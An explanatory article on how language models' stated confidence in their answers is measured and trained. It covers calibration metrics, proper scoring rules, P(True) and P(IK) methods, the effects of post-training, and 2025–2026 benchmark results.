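# Training Language Models to Predict the Probability That Their Answers Are Correct

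## What does it mean to predict the probability that an answer is correct?

A language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It nearly always answers a factual question, and its false answers read as fluently as its true ones. One remedy is to ask the model to also give the probability that its answer is right. A user could then act on an answer given a 95% probability and look up one given 40%. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to write out this probability, and believed they were the first to get calibrated probabilities about a model's own answers this way. Researchers have since trained models to do this using both graded examples and rewards.

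The tools for judging these probabilities are much older than this training method and come from weather forecasting. A forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains or it doesn't, and somebody has to decide whether 70% was a good forecast. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, remarks that the mathematics is the same whether a person or a machine produced the probability.

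### One answer and its label

Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the remainder when 23 is divided by 4. The model correctly answered 3 and gave its confidence as "Medium", which the researchers treated as 50%. We can't tell from one case whether 50% was a good estimate. In hindsight, any number below 100% was too low, but a forecaster who always said 100% would not be useful.

Judging confidence takes many answers and, for each, a correctness label: 1 if the model's answer matches the accepted answer, 0 if it does not. Who or what decides on a match matters more than it may seem. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used exact string matching on one set of factual questions and a program that checks mathematical answers on another. Under exact matching "NYC" earns a 0 where the accepted answer is "New York City". A model that learns from such labels learns to predict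 the checker's verdict, which is close to the truth of the answer but can differ from it. (A paragraph that makes ten claims has no single label at all, and needs a different definition of calibration.)

### The probability of the words is a different number

Language models compute probabilities all the time, so it is tempting to read the confidence straight off the machinery. To write an answer $s$ to a question $x$, the model gives each token $s_i$ a probability that depends on the question and on the tokens before it. Their product is the probability of that exact string:

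$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

But an answer can be phrased in many ways, and a model splits the answer's probability among them. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*, using "computer" and "PC" as an example of two phrasings of one answer. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) give an example in which a model is asked "What is the capital of France?" and assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The most probable string has a probability of only 0.5, but the first two strings mean the same thing, and that meaning has a probability of 0.9.

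Their solution is to sample several answers, use a smaller model to check which ones imply each other, group those together, and add up the probabilities within each group. This works for short answers, but Lin and colleagues point out that a complex claim has too many paraphrases to list. Length also distorts an answer's probability, because each extra token multiplies it by a number no greater than 1. A long wording therefore tends to be less probable than a short one, whether or not it is true.

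Multiple-choice questions avoid some of this problem. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competing phrasings cannot change the model's choice if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. Suppose the leading option has 0.5, the runner-up 0.2, and all strings outside the list a total of 0.25. Even if every one of those strings were a rewording of the runner-up, it would reach only 0.45. The model's choice would stay the same, but the leading option's true share could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75, depending on how many of those strings are rewordings of it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes calibration as straightforward to study when answers are single tokens from a fixed list, and harder when the model writes freely.

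Even after adding up the probabilities of different phrasings, the 0.9 for "Paris" measures how often this model would answer Paris, not how likely Paris is to be right. A model that has learned a popular misconception could also repeat it 9 times in 10, and it would be wrong each time.

### An answer that is already right or wrong

Lin and colleagues also give an example in which GPT-3 answers "What is 952 – 55?" with 897, at a stated confidence of 61%. Subtraction isn't random, so what does the 61% refer to?

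Damani and colleagues note in a footnote that once the model has written its answer, the objective probability that it is correct is either 0 or 1, but a predictor short of information or computing power can still be uncertain. The predicted probability expresses what a predictor with those limits should believe, so two predictors can give the same answer different probabilities without either making a mistake. For example, someone with a calculator would give the subtraction answer 897 a probability of 100%, while someone who has only seen the model get about 24 of 40 similar subtractions right would give it 60%.

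Most of this uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from missing information. Some questions add aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the data. "Who won the match last night?" has several good answers, and the label depends on which match the answer key's author had in mind. A single percentage combines both kinds of uncertainty, so a user who sees a low one can't tell from it whether to look something up or rephrase the question.

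Bröcker recounts how the statistician Leonard Savage, following Bruno de Finetti, treated probability as entirely subjective. He defined a person's probability as the number the person would state under a suitable scoring system, without mentioning frequencies. Frequencies returned to the discussion later, after weather services had built up long archives of forecasts and outcomes. Confidence in a model's answer is a belief about that one answer, but anyone can check such beliefs against the frequency of correct answers over many questions.

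### Calibration and discrimination

Write $q$ for the stated confidence and $a$ for the correctness label. The confidence is calibrated if, for every value $p$ that the forecaster uses,

$$\Pr(a = 1 \mid q = p) = p$$

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 70% should be correct. Calibration is measured over a set of answers rather than a single one, and it depends on which questions are in the set, so a model can be calibrated on trivia but very overconfident on arithmetic.

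The standard picture is the reliability diagram, which plots the share of right answers against the stated confidence. Calibrated confidence puts the points on the diagonal; points below it mean overconfidence. The standard number is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin $B_m$ take the average confidence, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$, and the share of right answers, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$. Then average the gaps, giving each bin weight according to its size:

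$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Discrimination is a separate quality: whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows, as a threshold slides down from 1 to 0, what share of the right answers and what share of the wrong ones lie above it. The area has a simpler reading. Draw one right answer $i$ and one wrong answer $j$ at random:

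$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(q_i > q_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(q_i = q_j)$$

A value of 1 means that every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one, and random guessing gives 0.5. The value depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them doesn't change it.

The Brier score responds to both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and label, and lower is better:

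$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - a_i)^2$$

If a model gives an answer a 90% probability of being correct, its squared error is 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A model that gives every answer 50% always has an error of 0.25, which is a useful baseline for reading results.

### Three forecasters

Take 100 answers, 60 of them right, and three forecasters who grade them.

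Forecaster A assigns every answer a 60% probability of being correct. All the answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so ECE is 0. The Brier score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Every comparison of a right answer with a wrong one is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5.

Forecaster B assigns 90% confidence to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% to the other 50, of which 15 are right. Confidence equals accuracy in both groups, so ECE is again 0. The first group contributes 45 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81 = 4.5 to the sum of squared errors and the second contributes 15 × 0.49 + 35 × 0.09 = 10.5, for a Brier score of 15/100 = 0.15. AUROC compares all 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 pairs, and another 45 × 5 + 15 × 35 = 750 pairs are ties, which count half. AUROC is therefore (1,575 + 375)/2,400,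 or about 0.81.

Forecaster C assigns 100% confidence to every answer. The only occupied bin has confidence 1 and accuracy 0.6, so ECE is 0.4. Each of the 40 wrong answers has a squared error of 1, so the Brier score is also 0.4. AUROC is 0.5.

| Forecaster | States | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% always | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| B | 90% or 30% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| C | 100% always | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

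A and B are equally well calibrated, but only B helps someone decide which answers to double-check. A model can be well calibrated just by reporting its overall accuracy as the probability for every answer. C always reports 100% confidence, so its ECE and Brier score both equal its error rate.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model only for answers that check out as correct. The resulting model behaved like Forecaster C. It answered 63.0% of the questions correctly, and when they asked how confident it was in its answers, its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, equal to its error rate, and its AUROC was 0.50.

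The same experiment also showed the reverse failure, in which confidence scores rank answers well but are inaccurate as probabilities. Damani and colleagues also measured confidence by averaging the probabilities of the tokens in the RLVR model's answer. This gave an AUROC of 0.72, the highest of the seven methods they compared, but an ECE of 0.36. They explain that the model had usually reached its answer while reasoning, which raised the token probabilities when it then wrote the answer down.

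### Why some scores reward honesty

The difference between the stated probability $q$ and the outcome $a$ is squared because penalizing the absolute difference, $|q - a|$, would reward overconfidence. Suppose a forecaster believes that an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Under the absolute penalty, stating 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while stating 100% gives only 0.4. The forecaster therefore does best by rounding any belief above 50% up to 100%.

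A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the probability the forecaster believes. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), the meteorologist Glenn Brier was the first to look for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by reporting dishonestly, in 1950. John McCarthy stated the general concept clearly in 1956.

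The proof for the Brier score takes three lines. Let the forecaster believe $p$ and state $q$. With probability $p$ the answer is right and costs $(1-q)^2$; otherwise it costs $q^2$. The expected cost is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = q^2 - 2pq + p = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on $q$. The first is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so the only optimal choice is to report $p$ honestly.

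The other common choice is the logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of $-\log q$ for a right answer and $-\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one. It is also strictly proper, and minimizing it is the same as fitting a model by maximum likelihood. The two scores differ in how they penalize confident mistakes. A wrong answer at 99% confidence gets a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the log score (with natural logarithms). At 99.99%, the Brier penalty rises only to just under 1, while the log penalty doubles to 9.2, and at 100% the log penalty is infinite. Whether the penalty has an upper limit becomes important when researchers use the score as a reward in training.

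Both scores rank honest forecasts best, but they can rank two imperfect forecasters differently. Suppose Forecaster B had given 100% instead of 90% to one of the five wrong answers in its 90% group. Its Brier score would go from 0.15 to about 0.152, still far better than A's, but its log score would become infinite, far worse than A's. Waghmare and Ziegel consider such disagreements unavoidable and advise choosing the score to suit the application.

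A scoring rule that is proper but not strictly proper can give a misstated probability the same expected score as an honest one. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, list misclassification error as an example. It counts only whether the forecast fell on the correct side of one half, so a forecaster who believes 60% gets the same score by saying 99%. Lin and colleagues note that their binned version of calibration error is not a proper scoring rule. Someone with Forecaster B's knowledge could ignore it, say 60% for every answer as Forecaster A does, and still have a perfect ECE.

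### Splitting a score into its parts

If one number mixes calibration with discrimination, can it be taken apart again? For any strictly proper score it can, and for the Brier score the algebra is already on the page. Put together all the answers that carry the same confidence $q_k$, and let $f_k$ be the share of them that are right. By the identity in the proof, with $f_k$ in place of $p$, their average cost is $(q_k - f_k)^2 + f_k(1 - f_k)$. Now average over the groups, with weights $w_k$ for their sizes and $\bar f$ for the overall accuracy. The last term splits once more, and the result is

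$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\bar f(1-\bar f)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (f_k - \bar f)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (q_k - f_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}$$

Uncertainty depends only on the questions and the answers, so the forecaster can't change it. Resolution, the informative part, is how much accuracy differs between the forecaster's groups. Miscalibration is the distance between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. The older literature calls it "reliability", which is confusing because less of it is better. Uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three forecasters. A has no resolution and no miscalibration, so its score is 0.24. B has a resolution of 0.3² = 0.09, because the accuracy of each of its groups is 0.3 from the average, so its score is 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.15. C has no resolution and a miscalibration of 0.4² = 0.16, so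 its score is 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40.

Miscalibration is easier to fix than low resolution. Suppose B halves its forecasts to 45% and 15%. Resolution stays at 0.09 because the groups haven't changed, but miscalibration rises to about 0.11 and the Brier score to 0.26. That is worse than the score of A, who knows nothing about individual answers. Bröcker's general result allows for this, since a better-informed forecaster always has at least as much resolution, but its total score can be better or worse if its forecasts are miscalibrated. Anyone with a record of past answers could correct B's halved forecasts by relabelling 45% as 90% and 15% as 30%, but no relabelling could turn A's forecasts into B's.

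A confidence signal can be well calibrated and still do poorly at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares signals on 842 matched test questions, of which the models got about 28% right. Verbalized confidence, which a model writes out, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.033, nearly the same as the 0.034 for an internal probe, a small predictor that uses the model's internal activity. But the probe had better resolution (0.052 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.152 against 0.171). The verbalized confidences clustered near the overall accuracy, and in nine of the ten experimental conditions they never went above 0.50. Ranking the signals by ECE alone would still have put verbalized confidence first.

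### What a low ECE can hide

The first weakness is that the results depend on the number of bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for 86 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, and got drastically different pictures from 9, 10 and 11 bins. Language models make this problem worse because they tend to give round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, answering questions from the exam-style test MMLU, kept mostly to values such as 90, 95 and 100. A small change in the number of bins then moves many answers across a boundary together, and going from 10 bins to 20 shifted ECE by up to about 13% of its value. The comparison of written confidence with the internal probe is even more sensitive to the number of bins. On the same 842 questions, the two are nearly tied with 10 bins, but written confidence clearly wins with 15, because the probe's ECE rises from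 0.034 to 0.050 while that of written confidence only reaches 0.037.

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) warns that errors can also cancel inside a bin. Suppose 50 answers have 81% confidence and 90% of them are right, while another 50 have 89% confidence and 80% of them are right. Both groups fall into the bin from 80% to 90%. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 85%, so ECE is 0, even though each group's confidence is off by nine points and the group with higher confidence is less accurate.

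Small bins instead overstate calibration error. If a model is perfectly calibrated at 70% confidence, its accuracy on ten such answers will still differ from 70% by 11 percentage points on average, by chance. ECE counts gaps in either direction as error, so these chance gaps don't cancel out. Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid choosing bins by sorting the answers by confidence and merging neighbouring groups wherever accuracy falls as confidence rises, until it no longer does. The remaining groups serve as the bins, with nothing to tune. The method assumes that higher confidence should never go with lower accuracy, and fixed bins remain common. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) review several other fixes and conclude that none of them turns an arbitrary choice of fixed bins into the standard one.

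*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that when accuracy is high, a predictor that always states high confidence gets a deceptively low ECE. On a test where 97 of 100 answers are right, Forecaster C's ECE drops from 0.4 to 0.03, even though it still assigns 100% to every answer and so doesn't distinguish the three wrong answers from the rest.

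## How much do models know about their own correctness before they are trained to report it?

The measures so far assume that we already have the model's confidence. Researchers can get this from a model that hasn't been trained to report it by reading its token probabilities, by sampling several answers and counting how often they agree, or by asking it for a number. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) uses the example question "Who was the third president of the United States?", for which the accepted answer is Thomas Jefferson.

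### Reading, sampling and asking

Suppose the model answers "Thomas Jefferson", with a probability of 0.6 for "Thomas" and 0.99 for "Jefferson" after "Thomas". The probability of the whole string is their product, about 0.59. Calculating it requires no further generation, but the developer has to expose the token probabilities, and many developers of closed models don't. The typical failure is a low probability that reflects doubt about the wording rather than the fact, as with "Paris" and "It's Paris". A false sentence can also get a high probability because each word follows naturally from the ones before it. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows".

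Sampling measures a model's confidence in an answer by how often that answer appears among several samples. For example, one of the prompts that Kadavath and colleagues wrote lists five answers to a question about a US president: "James Monroe", "Thomas Jefferson", "Jefferson", "Thomas Jefferson" and "George Washington". Under exact matching, "Thomas Jefferson" appears twice, which gives a confidence of 40%. If "Jefferson" counts as the same answer, the confidence is 60%. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of samples, but Xiong and colleagues found that the benefit levels off.

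Semantic entropy is the developed form of this idea. Kuhn and colleagues group the samples by meaning, as in their Paris example, and then compute how widely the probability is spread over the meanings $c$:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

If all samples mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. For the five sampled answers about presidents, using each answer's share of the samples as its probability, the entropy is 1.33 if "Jefferson" counts as a separate answer and 0.95 if it doesn't. Entropy describes the question rather than one answer. It can rank questions by risk, but checking its calibration requires first converting it to a probability.

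*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses semantic entropy to detect only "confabulations", which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily with the random seed. Asked for the target of the drug Sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the correct KRAS G12C and sometimes the incorrect KRAS G12D. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, semantic entropy detected errors consistently better than token-level confidence did. But if a model repeats the same misconception every time, the entropy is 0. Entropy can also be high when the answers are correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that entropy over the exact text of programs became a worse guide to correctness as models grew, because larger models write many different programs that all work.

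Someone who only has a chat window can most easily get a model's confidence by asking for it. The simplest prompt that Xiong and colleagues tried was "Read the question, provide your answer, and your confidence in this answer." A model might reply "Thomas Jefferson, 95%". This takes a few extra tokens, and the number is about the answer's meaning rather than its wording. Models are usually overconfident when asked this way, and most of the numbers they give are between 80% and 100%.

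### P(True): the model as judge of its own answer

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, nearly all of them not trained for conversation. They began with multiple-choice questions. When the options were lettered and the model only had to give the letter, the largest models' probabilities were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, and calibration improved with size. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) later found a similar pattern on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Where GPT-4 gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

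The good calibration depended on the question format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell, and even the 52-billion-parameter model seemed biased against choosing it. With this option, the model has to decide whether any of the listed answers is right, which is harder than ranking them.

To test the harder skill, they let the model write an answer and then showed it the question again with that answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A). This is still a token probability, but it is the probability of a verdict on the answer, so the answer's length and wording no longer lower it. The method requires a second call to the model.

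The researchers tested this on trivia, arithmetic, story completion, mathematical word problems and code. When the 52-billion-parameter model gave an answer a P(True) above 0.5, that answer was much more likely to be right than its answers in general. Without worked examples in the prompt, the model separated right answers from wrong ones noticeably well, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. They were typically near 50%, and on arithmetic almost all were above 50%. Adding twenty worked examples improved calibration more than AUROC.

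Showing the model five of its own samples before it judged one of them also helped on questions with short answers, though less on code and word problems. For example, the answer "James Monroe" may look plausible alone but less so beside three samples that say "Jefferson". Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than from larger ones. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between true and false, which would make them inherently hard for it to judge.

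### P(IK): predicting success before answering

P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it gives any answer. Kadavath and colleagues had to train the model to estimate this, so P(IK) doesn't measure what an untouched model can do. They sampled 30 answers to each training question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training set. They attached an extra output to the model and fine-tuned the whole network to predict these labels. They also considered having the model write out a percentage, but saw no major gains from it in early experiments.

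The table gives results for two versions of the 52-billion-parameter model, one trained only on the trivia set TriviaQA and the other on trivia, arithmetic, story completion (LAMBADA) and Python programming. Neither was trained on the word problems in GSM8K.

| Test | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
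| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The trivia-trained model ranked arithmetic questions very well by how likely it was to answer them correctly, but its confidence levels carried over to arithmetic much less well. Its Brier score there was 0.194, which training on arithmetic cut to 0.042. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained model gave nearly everything a low P(IK), and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 baseline.

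P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt. For "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", it rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, although the training had used only questions without added context.

A model that predicts whether it can answer a question may be drawing on self-knowledge, or it may have only learned which questions are hard for everybody. Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design but different training text, on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. B's was 0.477 on the questions that only B got right and 0.409 on the others. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models should have rated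 the same set higher. Part of the signal is therefore specific to the model, but the difference is only about six percentage points, and general difficulty could probably account for much of the signal. A high P(IK) also doesn't always mean that the model knows the answer. Owain Evans pointed out that a model asked to name a composite integer up to 100 can be right about 75% of the time by picking numbers at random.

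### What post-training did to calibration

Models like these only continue text. Developers turn them into assistants through post-training, which usually includes instruction tuning (training on example requests and responses) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the responses people prefer. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) shows reliability diagrams for GPT-4 before and after post-training, based on the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D on the same subset of the MMLU exam questions. Confidence generally matched accuracy before post-training, but calibration was significantly worse afterwards.

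*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) explains why reinforcement learning might harm calibration. The objective rewards a model for putting its probability on the preferred answer, rather than for matching how often each answer is right. Suppose option A is right in 70% of similar cases and option B in 30%. A model that imitates its training text should give A a probability of about 0.7. A model rewarded for each right answer gets the most reward by always choosing A, so training pushes that probability towards 1.

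Some of the miscalibration that follows RLHF is easy to correct. Kadavath and colleagues looked briefly at RLHF versions of their own models and found them badly miscalibrated, but largely fixed this with a single temperature adjustment, $T = 2.5$. Applying a temperature $T$ means raising each option's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With $T = 2.5$, two options at 99% and 1% become about 86% and 14%. The most likely option stays the same, and the same value of $T$ worked on three different tests, so RLHF had mostly exaggerated the probabilities rather than scrambled them. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that no temperature can correct, and the RLVR model that stated full confidence in every answer suggests that they were right.

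It is less clear which stage of post-training harms calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning caused the harm and that RLHF afterwards had little further effect. OpenAI's diagrams can't separate the two stages because they treat post-training as one step. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the harm to both stages and to the chat format itself, citing evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. This is a problem for P(True) in a chat assistant, because the method has the model judge its own output.

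### Two verdicts on asking for a number

If post-training spoils the token probabilities, does it spoil the written number as well? Tian and colleagues concluded that it often doesn't. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 on trivia, school science (SciQ) and TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Because most of these models hid their token probabilities, the researchers drew ten samples and used the share of the most common answer. They compared this with a stated number, and also with a prompt that asks for several guesses and a probability for each. These are the ECE values for GPT-4:

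| Test | Share of ten samples | One guess, stated number | Four guesses, stated numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

The stated number is better calibrated than the sample-based estimate in every row, and asking for four guesses helps a great deal on the two harder tests. Tian and colleagues compare the benefit of multiple guesses to a finding from psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives first. Claude 1 was an exception to the advantage of stated numbers on SciQ, with an ECE of 0.216 from samples and 0.265 from a single stated number.

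Xiong and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They used the plain prompt on eight sets of questions, on topics including arithmetic, dates, object counting, sports, law and ethics. GPT-4 had an average ECE of 0.180 and an average AUROC of 0.627, while GPT-3.5 had 0.377 and 0.551. GPT-3's average AUROC was 0.513, which means its stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

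The two papers' measurements conflict less than their conclusions do, because Tian and colleagues asked whether a model's stated confidence is better than the alternative, while Xiong and colleagues asked whether it is good. An ECE of 0.350 on TruthfulQA is better than 0.445, but it is still too high for anyone to rely on the stated confidence. Comparisons of ECE between the papers are rough, since Tian and colleagues mention squaring the gaps in their version. The test questions also differ, and recalling a trivia answer is a different task from working through a problem or applying professional law.

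The prompts explain another part of the poor averages, which come from asking for one answer and one number. When Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for several guesses instead of step-by-step reasoning and one number, average ECE fell from 0.250 to 0.178 and AUROC rose from 0.564 to 0.652. That supports the advice in *Just Ask for Calibration*, though at an AUROC of 0.652, confidence still only weakly separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

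Finally, the groups differ in how much weight they give to discrimination. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 93.6% of the GSM8K word problems right and stated 100% confidence in every answer, right or wrong. Like Forecaster C on an easy test, it had a low ECE (0.064) and no discrimination.

### More alternatives, more samples, more models

Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, extend the idea of asking for several guesses. They noticed that a model asked for two guesses can assign probabilities that add up to 110%. Their prompt asks for every possible answer with a probability for each, and requires the probabilities to sum to 1. For open questions, where no list can be complete, a "none of the above" entry covers all other answers.

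On three multiple-choice tests, GPT-4.1 had an ECE of 0.263 with a single stated confidence, 0.178 with two guesses and 0.136 with a full distribution. AUROC rose from 0.648 to 0.760, and accuracy barely changed. On open questions, ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.100. Without the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, ECE on the multiple-choice tests rose to 0.223. Rescaling those probabilities afterwards by simple division lowered it to 0.109, which was better than the model's own distribution, but on open questions the same division lowered AUROC from 0.733 to 0.674. The method is weakest when the model can't predict the possible answers.

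Whether extra samples are worth the compute depends on the kind of mistake. For GPT-3.5, Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among five samples raised average AUROC from 0.564 to 0.730. Much of the gain came from GSM8K, where AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.927. On StrategyQA, a commonsense test, it rose only from 0.598 to 0.608.

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) got the opposite ranking with newer models. They gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 trivia questions and compared three signals.

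| Signal | AUROC, DeepSeek Flash | AUROC, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| P(True), asked afterwards as a number | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more samples | 0.765 | 0.790 |

All three extra samples agreed with four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight. This probably explains much of the disagreement with the earlier study, because an arithmetic slip tends to give a different answer on each attempt, while a false belief about a boxer gives the same answer every time. With only eight or nine errors per model, though, a few different answers would change these figures noticeably.

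Meyer and colleagues also kept the answers fixed and reworded the request for confidence, either by paraphrasing it or by asking for the probability of being wrong. The confidence scores changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and the rewording alone moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8. Someone who publishes answers above that threshold and checks the rest would therefore publish some answers under one wording that they would check under another.

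More samples from one model can't expose an error that the model always repeats, but a second model might. MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* describes work by Kimia Hamidieh and colleagues, who compare the meaning of a model's answer with the answers of a few similar models. They add this disagreement to the disagreement among the model's own samples. On ten tasks, the sum identified unreliable answers better than either measure alone. The researchers tried more complicated ways of choosing the other models, but using models from different companies worked best. The method did well on questions with one correct answer and may do worse on open-ended ones. It also can't catch an error that all the models share, which is a real possibility when they are trained on much of the same public text.

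### Where frontier models stood in 2026

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced one of the hardest tests that also record confidence. For each of its 2,500 expert-level questions, a model gives an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. Scale AI publishes the results with a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across bins. Large gaps therefore count for more than they do in ECE.

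In September 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reported that most models had errors above 70%. The leading models have since done better, according to Scale AI figures of 18 February 2026 in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The table shows these figures alongside the ECE of the stated confidences in the September 2026 trivia study by Meyer and colleagues.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
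|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% (RMS) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% (RMS) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% (RMS) |
| TriviaQA, 99 questions | Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.9% | 4.8% (ECE) |
| TriviaQA, 99 questions | DeepSeek Flash | 90.9% | 2.9% (ECE) |

The measures differ, but not by enough to explain a tenfold gap. These models state high confidence on both easy and hard questions, which is about right for the easy ones. This also makes improvement on the hard test difficult to interpret. If a model always stated 90% confidence and its accuracy rose from 5% to 45%, its calibration error would fall from 85% to 45%, even though it had become no better at identifying which of its answers were likely to be wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* warns against treating calibration error as a hallucination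 rate, since a model that invents every answer and gives each one 0% confidence has a calibration error of 0.

Some of the measured error also comes from correct answers being marked wrong, which makes a confident model look overconfident. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked and revised the exam. On the questions that needed revision, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 19.0% to 48.9% and its calibration error fell from 74% to 45%. Meyer and colleagues had the same problem on a small scale when exact matching marked "Hazell" wrong because the answer key had "James Hazell".

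Differences between models are now large. *ConfidenceBench* (July 2026) tested fifteen of them. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score of any model, 0.103, about the same as a human tester's 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, with 82.7% of its answers right. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for picking one of four options at random and always reporting 25% confidence.

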